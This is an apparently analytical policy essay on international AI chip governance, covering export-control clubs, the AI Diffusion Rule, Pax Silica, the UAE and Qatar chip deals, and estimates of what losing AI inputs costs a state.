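Belfield thinks supplier states would have their own reasons to take part. A government that has imposed safety rules at home wouldn't want to sell chips to a compute haven that could undercut its companies and endanger its population. Buyers that disliked the agreement would still have a reason to join, because they would want to keep importing chips.

MIRI expects the burden of monitoring to fall as membership grows, because each new member leaves one fewer country to watch for secret projects and one more to share the work. In Nordhaus's clubs, by contrast, each new member reduces the tariff revenue of the others. But the monitoring burden is heaviest at the beginning, when small countries with little intelligence capacity will be most reluctant to sign. MIRI proposes that the United States and China join early and do most of the early monitoring,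 and that wealthier members help poorer ones.

China is the hardest case for O'Keefe and Belfield. O'Keefe concedes that his scheme would be "seriously weakened" if China stayed out and built an independent chip industry, and he leaves open whether to admit states that aren't democracies. Belfield expects his agency to begin without China because of mutual hostility, Chinese anger at the chip controls and Western fear of espionage. If China were a member, as in the MIRI draft, outsiders would lose their most likely alternative supplier, but the two main rivals in AI would have to agree before other states came under pressure.

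Belfield also expects resentment elsewhere. Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty object that it allows some states to have a dangerous technology and forbids it to others, and he accepts that a chip agreement might face the same complaint. He says limits might be resented by the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, large chip importers that lacked effective frontier AI rules when he wrote.

The middle-power plan relies more on trade. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider's research crossed agreed red lines, members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then with sanctions and embargoes, and finally with complete economic isolation. The import restrictions most resemble a penalty tariff, since a country with many customers can impose them even if it makes no chips.

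No signatory would have to act until the group reached its two 20 percent thresholds, so early signatories would not have to face a superpower alone. The European Union and India would together roughly meet both thresholds. They would have ASML, which makes lithography machines, but none of the leading makers of AI chips or memory, so much of their immediate leverage over American developers would come from their markets.

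A fifth of the world economy may not be enough. It is far less than Hagen and Schneider's clubs needed when outsiders retaliated, although their figure is for tariffs on all goods and may not carry over to AI. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, criticises a middle-power strategy of this kind for having no off-ramps and rewarding any member that defects. A superpower could offer one member a good deal to leave while threatening another. The plan's supporters hope instead that one superpower will join. The other would then face isolation from most of the world economy and might follow.

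### The AI Diffusion Rule

No government has adopted any of these plans. The most similar measure to become law is the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), which the Biden administration issued in its last days. The rule divided countries into three groups and set different terms for each.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom | No national cap for companies based there |
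| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, with several ways to get more |
| Bottom | States under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and also Macau | Officials presume refusal |

A buyer in the middle group could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these didn't count towards its country's cap. A company that passed a security review could buy about 320,000 over two years. Cloud companies from the top group could qualify to build in middle-group countries, but could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing in any one such country and no more than 25 percent outside the top group. A government could double its national cap to about 100,000 by signing an arrangement that aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security policies with Washington's.

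In return, companies had to guard their data centres and account for their chips. Even buyers in the top group had to certify that they wouldn't pass chips to companies from other countries without American permission, or rent them to such companies to train the largest models. They had to file this certificate with the U.S. Department of Commerce once their imports under the exemption reached about 16,000 H100s. The department also began to control the weights of the most powerful closed models. It even claimed authority over weights that a foreign company had trained abroad, if the data centre used controlled chips.

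These terms were mostly meant to keep chips and models away from China, though they resembled conditional denial. They didn't require governments to adopt the safety rules that Belfield and O'Keefe have in mind. Most of the obligations fell on companies, and the US government alone decided which group a country belonged to. A country in the middle group could earn a bigger allocation, but it couldn't enter the top group by accepting the same obligations as Japan or Germany. Under Belfield's scheme, an international agency would check whether each state met common safeguards, and those that did could import.

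The rule put ten members of the European Union in the top group and the other 17 in the middle group, so companies in a single market faced different limits. The European Commission protested on the day the rule came out, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Poland, a NATO ally, also objected to its place in the middle group.

In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, days before companies had to comply with most of it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry and American partners and allies were protesting at the time. The presidency had also changed hands, so it is hard to tell how much the protests mattered. Because the caps were never enforced, nobody learned whether governments would have accepted new obligations to escape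 them.

Washington then turned to promoting exports. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), the Commerce Department invited American-led consortia in March 2026 to propose complete packages of AI technology for sale abroad, while tightening its review of who could buy advanced chips. On 19 November 2026, the department issued a rule that formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including several licence exceptions and the controls on model weights. The new rule also added restrictions aimed at chip diversion and remote access and, according to Morrison Foerster, kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The United States can therefore still claim authority over foreign-made AI chips bound for any country, but it has withdrawn most of the published terms under which countries in the middle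 group could have obtained more of them.

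## The case for withholding inputs from rivals whatever they sign

Belfield and O'Keefe would sell chips to a state that accepted the right obligations. Some supporters of strict export controls think no promise China could make today would justify selling it chips. They want to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI by denying China chips, and they do not think a signature is worth giving up part of that lead. In December 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this approach a "strategy of control", as distinct from a "strategy of leverage" that uses AI exports to win concessions.

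### US policy since October 2022

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the best-known statement of the aim in a speech three weeks before the chip controls began. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which staying a couple of generations ahead was enough. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Under the sliding scale, officials could allow exports of an older chip once American firms had moved far enough past it. The new aim sets no such threshold, because a lead can always be larger.

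The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave mostly military reasons for the controls. The bureau said China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up battlefield decisions and monitor its citizens. It also said that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it harder to tell what a product was for. It therefore required Americans to get a licence before helping to make the most advanced chips in China, even if they couldn't determine how the chips would be used. If officials can't tell whether chips are for a hospital or a missile designer, a promise about their use gives little assurance.

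The bureau would refuse most applications by default. It would decide case by case on chipmaking equipment going to factories in China owned by American or certain allied companies. This exception depended on who owned the factory, so Beijing could do nothing to qualify for it.

The controls have since expanded unevenly, as Morrison Foerster describes, with some loosening for Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips. Under the rule of November 2026, a firm needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide significant computing, equivalent to about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or another state under a US arms embargo. The requirement depends on where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters, so a Chinese company can't escape it by opening its records to inspectors.

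Many in Congress want to go further. In December 2025, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told senators that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). The next month, the House passed a bipartisan bill to extend the chip controls to cloud access. Republican congressman Michael McCaul expects both parties to support chip legislation in the next Congress, according to Tao (2026). Belfield's assumption that the controls would last looks sound so far, at least in Congress, but this political support would also make it hard for a president to trade them away.

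### From computing power to capability

The argument for withholding chips starts from the claim that computing power largely decides who has the best models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made this case most persistently. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he predicted that building AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips. He thought only well-enforced export controls could stop China from getting that many. He argued that more efficient training doesn't change this, because a company that learns to train a model for half the money will spend the same money on a better model.

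Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that better algorithms come from computing power, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments. The company cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. It thinks this could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

The length of the lead from that ratio depends on how fast training gets cheaper. Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability was falling fourfold a year. At that rate, a country with an eleventh of the leader's computing power would match the leader's current best model in about 21 months (log 11 ÷ log 4 = 1.7 years). At the 60-fold rate that MIRI suggested for those catching up, it would take seven months. Both lags would be shorter if the follower also added chips.

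The gap in models has been smaller than the gap in chips might suggest. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it was "at least several months". The company attributes China's progress to talented researchers, gaps in the controls and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that by July Anthropic was warning that unauthorised distillation was helping Chinese rivals catch up rapidly. That is a reason to crack down on distillation, but it also weakens the claim that chips decide the outcome. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of being unwilling to consider evidence against its position.

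### Why a promise isn't enough

In February 2025, Amodei told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that one law can make all American AI companies be careful together, but that no such law covers the United States and China. He was willing to try for agreements, but guessed that treaties might make things 10 percent safer.

A pause in AI development would be especially hard to check. Anthropic, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, says that well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. The MIRI draft would put inspectors in data centres to verify this. Supporters of control doubt that inspectors would find everything, and every chip sold is one more for inspectors to track.

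The more a seller stands to lose if a buyer cheats, the surer it must be that the buyer will keep its commitments. Suppose the seller gains $1 billion if the buyer keeps them and loses $9 billion if the buyer cheats. The sale is worthwhile only if the chance that the buyer will keep them is above 90 percent. If the loss would be $99 billion, the chance has to be above 99 percent. Amodei clearly thinks the loss would be enormous. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports that he compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Someone who expects AI to change the military balance more slowly could accept a much less reliable promise.

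A buyer that breaks an agreement also keeps its chips, a risk that O'Keefe and MIRI try to limit. When ChinaTalk asked Amodei about Chinese companies that rent American chips, he was less worried because the provider can cut them off. A renter would keep any model it had already trained, while an owner can go on to make "model after model". Amodei still wanted large-scale renting to stop eventually.

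### What the lead is for

Amodei wants the lead partly so that American developers can slow down. He told ChinaTalk that if the United States is two years ahead, it might use six months to make its systems safe and still be in front. If the two countries are level, each fears both what the other's AI might do by accident and what the other might do with it, so neither can wait. He acknowledged that the plan might be futile. On the figures above, a six-month pause would reduce a 21-month lead to 15 months and a seven-month lead to one month, though developers might not use the time for safety.

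A lead might also improve the terms of a later deal. Anthropic calls it a "prerequisite" for democracies to get favourable terms from authoritarian states, and thinks talks with China on AI safety will go best when the American advantage is large.

The controls need to hold for only a few years to serve these purposes. Amodei accepted in 2025 that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but called that almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest. The Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes a September 2026 essay in which he wrote of widening the lead over the next three to five years. By contrast, a club that uses chips as a penalty needs them to stay scarce for as long as it wants its members to comply.

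### What permanent denial does to a club

A penalty encourages a state to join only if joining ends the penalty. Suppose an AI agreement's obligations would cost an outsider $8 billion a year, and going without foreign chips costs it $20 billion.

| | Outsider joins ($bn) | Outsider stays out ($bn) | Net gain from joining ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial ends on joining | −8 | −20 | 12 |
| Denial continues regardless | −28 | −20 | −8 |

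Doubling the cost of going without chips raises the gain from joining in the top row to $32 billion. The gain in the bottom row stays the same, because the outsider pays the extra $20 billion whether or not it joins.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat meant to change someone's behaviour needs a matching assurance that the punishment won't follow if they comply. When a guard orders an intruder to stop, the intruder has to believe that the guard will shoot if he keeps going and won't shoot if he stops.

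The outsider doesn't have to be certain that the suppliers will restore its chips. In the example, joining pays if it sees more than a 40 percent chance, since 40 percent of the $20 billion penalty is the $8 billion it would spend on its obligations. If the penalty were $40 billion, any chance above 20 percent would be enough. But the outsider must see some chance, and American officials have given China little reason to see one. If the United States wants the largest possible lead, it has a reason to withhold chips even if China complies with safety rules. Amodei has also written that a temporary lead might become durable, because AI can help to build better AI. A Chinese official who took that seriously would expect the United States to have even less reason to sell later.

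China's commerce ministry condemned Amodei's September essay, which asked Washington to sell China neither powerful AI chips nor the equipment to make them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Amodei also wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that the two positions contradict each other. The newspaper also pointed to Anthropic's commercial interest in holding back competitors. Anthropic and the Chinese government both have obvious stakes in the argument, but Bauschard (2026), an American critic of the essay, raises a similar problem in *The Race to What?*, asking how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

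Supporters of control can answer that they would judge denial by how far it slows China down, not by whether it persuades Beijing to sign. That position is consistent, but it limits what members of an agreement can ask of one another. If China stays outside and keeps developing AI, members can accept safety rules that delay them by less than their lead, but not the indefinite halt in the MIRI draft, because China would eventually pass them.

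### Opening the terms later

The refusal to trade may be provisional. Amodei told ChinaTalk that truly convincing evidence of danger to every country could make cooperation possible, and better verification would weaken one of his main objections to it. Talks can continue in the meantime. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution podcast after leaving office that the Biden administration's approach was to "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to keep the rivalry from turning into conflict.

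Waiting protects the supplier from a bad bargain, but it offers little assurance unless the supplier states in advance what evidence or inspections would be enough. The offer may also lose its value during the delay. Chips are worth most to China while it can't make good ones itself, which is also when supporters of control most want to withhold them. China might no longer need the chips by the time those supporters felt safe enough to sell them.

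A partial offer might be easier to make. Amodei wrote in 2025 that he wanted to keep China from gaining military dominance but that it should still enjoy AI's benefits in science and medicine. In principle, an American company could provide some of these benefits through a model that it hosts and can switch off. But Chhabra told senators that in September 2025 Amodei's own company, Anthropic, barred companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions.

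### Permanent outsiders and possible recruits

The view is much less absolute about other countries. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate safety rules, defend one another and share AI's economic benefits. Like-minded democracies would join first, and less closely aligned states could follow if they met the coalition's standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join. For the less closely aligned states, the plan is much like the conditional denial O'Keefe describes.

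China could formally qualify, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. For the Chinese Communist Party, that would mean giving up methods it uses to govern. An obligation that threatens a government's hold on power may harm it more than any shortage of chips, so China's eligibility probably makes little practical difference.

The strategy that the Carnegie Endowment described in 2024 would include fewer countries. It would certainly include Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States, and probably allies that are important to the supply chain, such as Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. It would leave out India, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, which have weaker ties to Washington. Its supporters fear that a host government could steal a model from a data centre on its soil,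 or seize the site as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. They also worry that more countries at the frontier would make a dangerous race harder to manage.

Yet an offer of chips might work best on these states. They want to build large AI industries but can't make advanced chips, and Carnegie thought in 2024 that China had too few to supply them. Shutting them out permanently would waste that leverage. A club could instead deny chips to China unconditionally and offer them to everyone else on stated terms. In its first years, this would closely resemble Belfield's plan, which he also expects to begin without China.

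The US government has not published such terms. The November 2026 rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that they would end up in China. It exempted qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, so the easiest way for any of the five countries to get chips is to host an American company's data centre.

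## The case for supplying AI inputs widely

Nvidia and several officials in the Trump administration think the United States will gain more influence by selling AI inputs than by withholding them, and they welcome other countries' reliance on American technology. The Chinese government and many developing countries also want wider supply, but they want to end that reliance and argue that a country's access to AI shouldn't depend on which bloc it belongs to.

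### Customers as a strategic asset

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the chip controls had failed. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in about four years, and that the controls had spurred Chinese firms to develop their own chips. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, measured success in the AI race by market share and wanted most of the world to run on American chips and models. The US government later let Nvidia sell its H200 chips in China for similar reasons.

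The argument relies partly on the difficulty of switching suppliers. Most AI developers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A country that already uses Nvidia's chips would have to adapt that software and retrain its engineers to move to Huawei's, so it will probably buy from Nvidia again.

American sales may also deprive foreign rivals of the customers they need to pay for research. Suppose a rival spends $5 billion designing a chip and sells each one for $5,000 more than it costs to make. It needs a million sales to break even. If an American competitor takes half of those sales, the rival loses $2.5 billion and has less to spend on its next chip.

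This effect is probably weak for now. A memory shortage limits how many chips Huawei can make, so the company couldn't serve many more customers even if Nvidia stopped selling to them. The Chinese government can also cover the losses of a company it considers strategic. Competition for foreign buyers would hurt Huawei more once it had chips to spare.

The American AI Exports Program puts the commercial argument into practice. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited companies to form groups to sell complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. Americans should normally own most of any company whose model is in the package, and at least 51 percent of the hardware's value should come from the United States. No group may include a firm from a "country of concern", a legal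 category that includes China. In exceptional cases, a foreign company may provide the models or most of the hardware for a package sold in its own country. This exception might appeal to governments that want a national AI industry.

By July the agency had received 78 applications. In November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups led by 19 companies, according to Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). American officials will introduce these groups to foreign governments, prioritise their licence applications and refer them to public lenders, but won't guarantee a licence or a loan.

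Proposals to the AI Exports Program have a stronger case if they target markets where buyers are choosing between technology from the United States and from a country of concern. The selection criteria cover national security and cybersecurity, but not whether the buyer's government regulates frontier AI. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should use the program as economic statecraft and not just approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. If a sale would have happened without official help, the government can hardly expect a concession in return.

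### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a State Department initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. It began in December 2025 with a declaration of principles. The think tank ITIF (2026) counts seven original signatories (the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel), while the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven. India joined in February 2026 and the European Union in June, and by August there were 25 signatories.

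The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands among the consortium's members. Belfield thought a chip agreement would need these four supplier states and a fifth, Taiwan, which had guest status at the launch, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. The supplier states therefore already have a forum where they could discuss conditional denial, but they have been using it for other purposes. In June, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI under the initiative. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, which is nearly the opposite of what Belfield and O'Keefe would ask of members.

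On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a further document, the San Francisco Declaration. The partners were the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Israel and two Gulf states, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The Netherlands, home of ASML, was not among them. The signatories want to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology, as Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, reports. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists five proposed working groups, which cover:

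- innovation policy
- the adoption of advanced AI
- supply-chain cooperation
- secure industrial hubs
- technology security and resilience

The declaration leaves open how governments will carry out these plans. It imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Signatories can trade with outsiders as before, so the declaration creates no penalty for staying out.

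The rewards for joining are also fairly small so far. In August the State Department launched Pax Pass, a scheme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026). The department has offered up to $50 million for a system that would verify sensitive cargo and clear trusted shipments faster, starting in Panama. In March it said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of that $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent.

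A government that joins an AI agreement can face opposition at home. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

Countries' access to chips has depended little on whether they signed AI agreements. In March, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that Pax Silica had no licensing requirements attached. By July, the United States was enforcing its worldwide chip licence requirement only for certain groups of countries and for companies based in places such as China. Buyers in most other countries could import advanced chips without a licence, whether or not their governments had signed anything. Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, also signed the San Francisco Declaration. The next day, the US government filed the rule that requires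 licences for advanced chips going to Singapore.

### What the Gulf states gave

The United Arab Emirates got a much more valuable concession. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a Federal Register rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, lets its government agencies import advanced AI chips without a licence, along with eight American companies that operate there: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The rule also approves two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42, until 6 April 2027. If they haven't become American companies by then, they will have to apply to stay approved.

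Unlisted buyers in the UAE still need a licence. For a few months, an unlisted Emirati company therefore faced stricter rules than a Brazilian one, which needed no licence until November. The rule makes it easier for approved buyers to get not only chips but also military equipment, some satellites, and technology for oil production and nuclear power.

The Commerce Department justifies the upgrade by citing the UAE's role as a defence partner and its help during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American military campaign against Iran. It also cites more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's efforts to stop sensitive goods from being diverted. When the two governments agreed to cooperate on AI in May 2025, the White House said the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

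Qatar reached its own agreement in November. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) says the department will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI in general.) Up to 200,000 of the chips can go to American companies' data centres in Qatar, and up to 100,000 to QAI, the national AI company.

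| | UAE | Qatar |
|---|---|---|
| Investment and trade | More than $1 trillion invested in the US | An economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion |
| Military and security ties | Major Defense Partner; help in the campaign against Iran | A long history of security cooperation |
| Protection of chips | Export controls, with a US control officer in the country | Rules on physical and remote access, and checks on customers |
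| Rules for frontier AI development | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Countries have secured these arrangements through investment, alignment with the United States and protection against diversion, not through AI safety. The department lists its reasons together without weighting them, so it is hard to say which mattered most. A government that wanted the same treatment would have to negotiate its own deal rather than meet a published standard, and few countries have a trillion dollars to invest or a useful position in a war with Iran.

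The security terms could still help a later safety agreement. Its inspectors would need to know where chips are and who is renting them, and both deals already require some of those checks. American officials could add safety conditions when they renew an approval or authorise another shipment, provided they were willing to turn down a partner that rejected those conditions.

### When dependence creates leverage

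A supplier with many customers has leverage over them only if it is willing to cut them off. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how economic networks can become tools of coercion. As a network grows, traffic often concentrates in a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can monitor the traffic or shut others out. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging system through which banks arrange international payments. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

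Nvidia's chips and CUDA resemble such a hub, but a buyer can weigh the risk of exclusion before it commits. The more damage a supplier could do by cutting a buyer off, the more trustworthy it has to seem to make the sale. Suppose American technology is worth $10 billion more to a country than the best alternative, and losing access later would cost it $40 billion. The country should choose the American technology only if it puts the chance of a cut-off below 25 percent ($10 billion ÷ $40 billion). If the loss would be $80 billion, the chance has to be below 12.5 percent.

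A supplier can ease this worry by giving the kind of assurance Schelling described and stating exactly which actions would end supply. A country that intends to comply may then see little risk in depending on the supplier, though it would still lose $40 billion if it broke the terms. The assurance would do little to reassure the country if the terms kept changing.

American policy has changed often enough to worry buyers. Washington announced national chip caps in January 2025, abandoned them in May, and required licences for five more countries in November 2026. Companies with sales under way had 90 days to obtain these licences, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), and the government didn't ask for public comments before the rule took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote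 Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also said the United States was committed to the global adoption of American technology. The bureau may have good reasons to act quickly against smuggling, but doing so also makes the supply less dependable.

Even officials who promote American technology recognise the concern. When India joined Pax Silica, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of the initiative, said "we say no to weaponised dependency" (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026). Carnegie warns that American technology will have to compete with home-grown options in countries such as India, and says the State Department should avoid coercion. It also notes that the UAE has increasingly worked with China to develop its AI capacity.

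Buyers who look for an alternative may not find one soon. Russia began building its own bank-messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians proposed cutting it off from SWIFT, but the system was still far from a full replacement when Western governments had major Russian banks disconnected in 2022. Chips may be even harder to replace because Huawei can make so few, so buyers could remain dependent for years even if they resent it. The commercial strategy can therefore produce leverage for a while, but using that leverage gives every other customer a stronger reason to leave.

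Leverage also depends on who operates the hardware. In Qatar, American companies could stop serving a customer without having to recover any chips from QAI. But the more they earn from those data centres, the harder they are likely to lobby against a cut-off.

### Access without a bloc

China has made the most prominent case for universal access. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and technological monopolies that disrupt the supply chain. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. China would benefit from an end to chip controls, and it has itself used supply as leverage by requiring licences for rare earth exports.

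Many countries besides China want access. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese-drafted resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it. The resolution called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, but it didn't oblige anyone to sell chips.

Some supporters of universal access would accept conditions. A government may not want to choose between Washington and Beijing but may still accept inspections that apply equally to everyone. Similarly, the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises its parties' right to peaceful nuclear technology, whatever their alliances, as long as they accept the treaty's limits. Belfield's plan could be just as neutral if an international agency applied the same tests to China as to Japan.

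If states could buy chips whether or not they accepted the safety rules, members would have nothing to withhold from those that refused, and an agreement would have to attract states with other rewards. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues suggest an international partnership to develop advanced AI and share it with underserved countries. They recognise that this could also spread dangerous capabilities, so even a body created to widen access might have to refuse some requests.

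## What losing AI inputs costs a state

If a state loses access to AI inputs, its businesses may get the benefits of AI later, or pay more for inferior chips and rented computing. Companies may build their data centres elsewhere, and the state's armed forces and spies may fall behind their rivals. Adding these losses together would count some of them twice, because a company that pays extra for substitute chips does so to avoid part of the delay.

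### Growth multiplied by delay

Suppose AI adds 0.5 percent to a country's GDP each year, and denial keeps the country half a year behind. It then lacks the latest half-year of gains, so its GDP is about 0.25 percent lower than it would have been, every year until it catches up. If AI adds g percent a year and the delay is L years, the yearly loss is about g × L percent of GDP. For comparison, the 4 percent tariff in Nordhaus's example cost the United States about 0.1 percent of GDP.

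*The Global Impact of AI* (2025), by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and five other IMF economists, estimates g. It first estimates how much AI might raise productivity in each country, based on how many jobs AI could affect, how ready the country's institutions and workforce are, and how easily the country can get chips, computing and data. A model of the world economy then simulates how these gains affect investment, prices and trade. In the simulations, world GDP after ten years is 1.3 percent higher if the productivity gains are small and nearly 4 percent higher if they are large, or roughly 0.13 to 0.4 percent a year. The model leaves out changes in unemployment and relies on assumptions about how quickly businesses adopt AI, so the paper describes its results as scenarios, not forecasts.

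The World Trade Organization is more optimistic. Its 2025 report, as the magazine Entrepreneur summarises it, projects that AI will raise world GDP by 12 to 13 percent by 2040, or about 0.8 percent a year.

This illustrative table multiplies those growth rates by three possible delays. The last row uses an invented growth rate to show what happens if AI transforms the economy.

| GDP growth from AI each year | Loss if 4 months behind | Loss if 9 months behind | Loss if 1 year behind |
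|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13% (IMF economists, low) | 0.04% | 0.10% | 0.13% |
| 0.4% (IMF economists, high) | 0.13% | 0.30% | 0.40% |
| 0.8% (WTO) | 0.27% | 0.60% | 0.80% |
| 10% (invented) | 3.3% | 7.5% | 10% |

Denial would have to set a country back nine months to hurt as much as the 4 percent tariff at the lowest growth rate, but only four days at the highest. The penalty therefore depends far more on how much growth a government expects from AI than on the exact length of the delay. Both published projections date from 2025, and a government that has seen models improve since then may well expect more growth.

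Comparing the best models available to a state with the best elsewhere can overstate or understate what the state loses. A business that is still learning to use last year's model loses little by waiting four months for the newest one. But a shortage of chips can also limit how widely a country uses the models it already has, which the comparison doesn't capture.

The IMF economists also simulate a scenario in which low-income countries and all emerging markets except China face continued barriers to advanced AI. Cerutti and colleagues write in a column on the study that, after ten years, these countries' output is about 1 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. In the high-growth case with open access, emerging markets gain 3.0 to 3.5 percent over the decade, so a 1 percent loss equals about three years of those gains. The 1 percent figure is probably the closest published estimate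 of what states outside an AI agreement might lose, though the scenario doesn't represent any particular export control.

A loss of 1 percent of GDP might not worry every government. The World Bank (2026) expects potential growth in emerging and developing economies to average 4.1 percent a year this decade, so the loss would equal about three months of growth at that rate.

### How far behind the free models are

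An outsider that can't buy access to the best closed models can still download open-weight ones, which are only a few months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares scores on an index of benchmarks and finds that the best open model it tracks, China's GLM-5.2, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general capability. The gap was wider in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 came out nearly ten months behind on the first index.

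Britain's AI Security Institute found that recent open models match the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to how the models perform on new work.

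The free models may soon fall further behind. Their leading developers are Chinese companies that have relied partly on American chips in other countries. Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to a report cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, rather than six months, if it loses all overseas computing, people familiar with the matter said in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, had planned to release its next flagship model in November 2026. The new American rule could push the launch into 2027, although better safeguards against distillation had already delayed it. Chinese models could trail their competitors by up to nine months, according to Ahmed's *Beijing's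 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

Controls aimed at China would then also hurt other states outside the agreement that relied on Chinese models. If AI adds 0.4 percent a year to GDP, a gap that widens from four months to nine would cost each of these countries another 0.17 percent of GDP.

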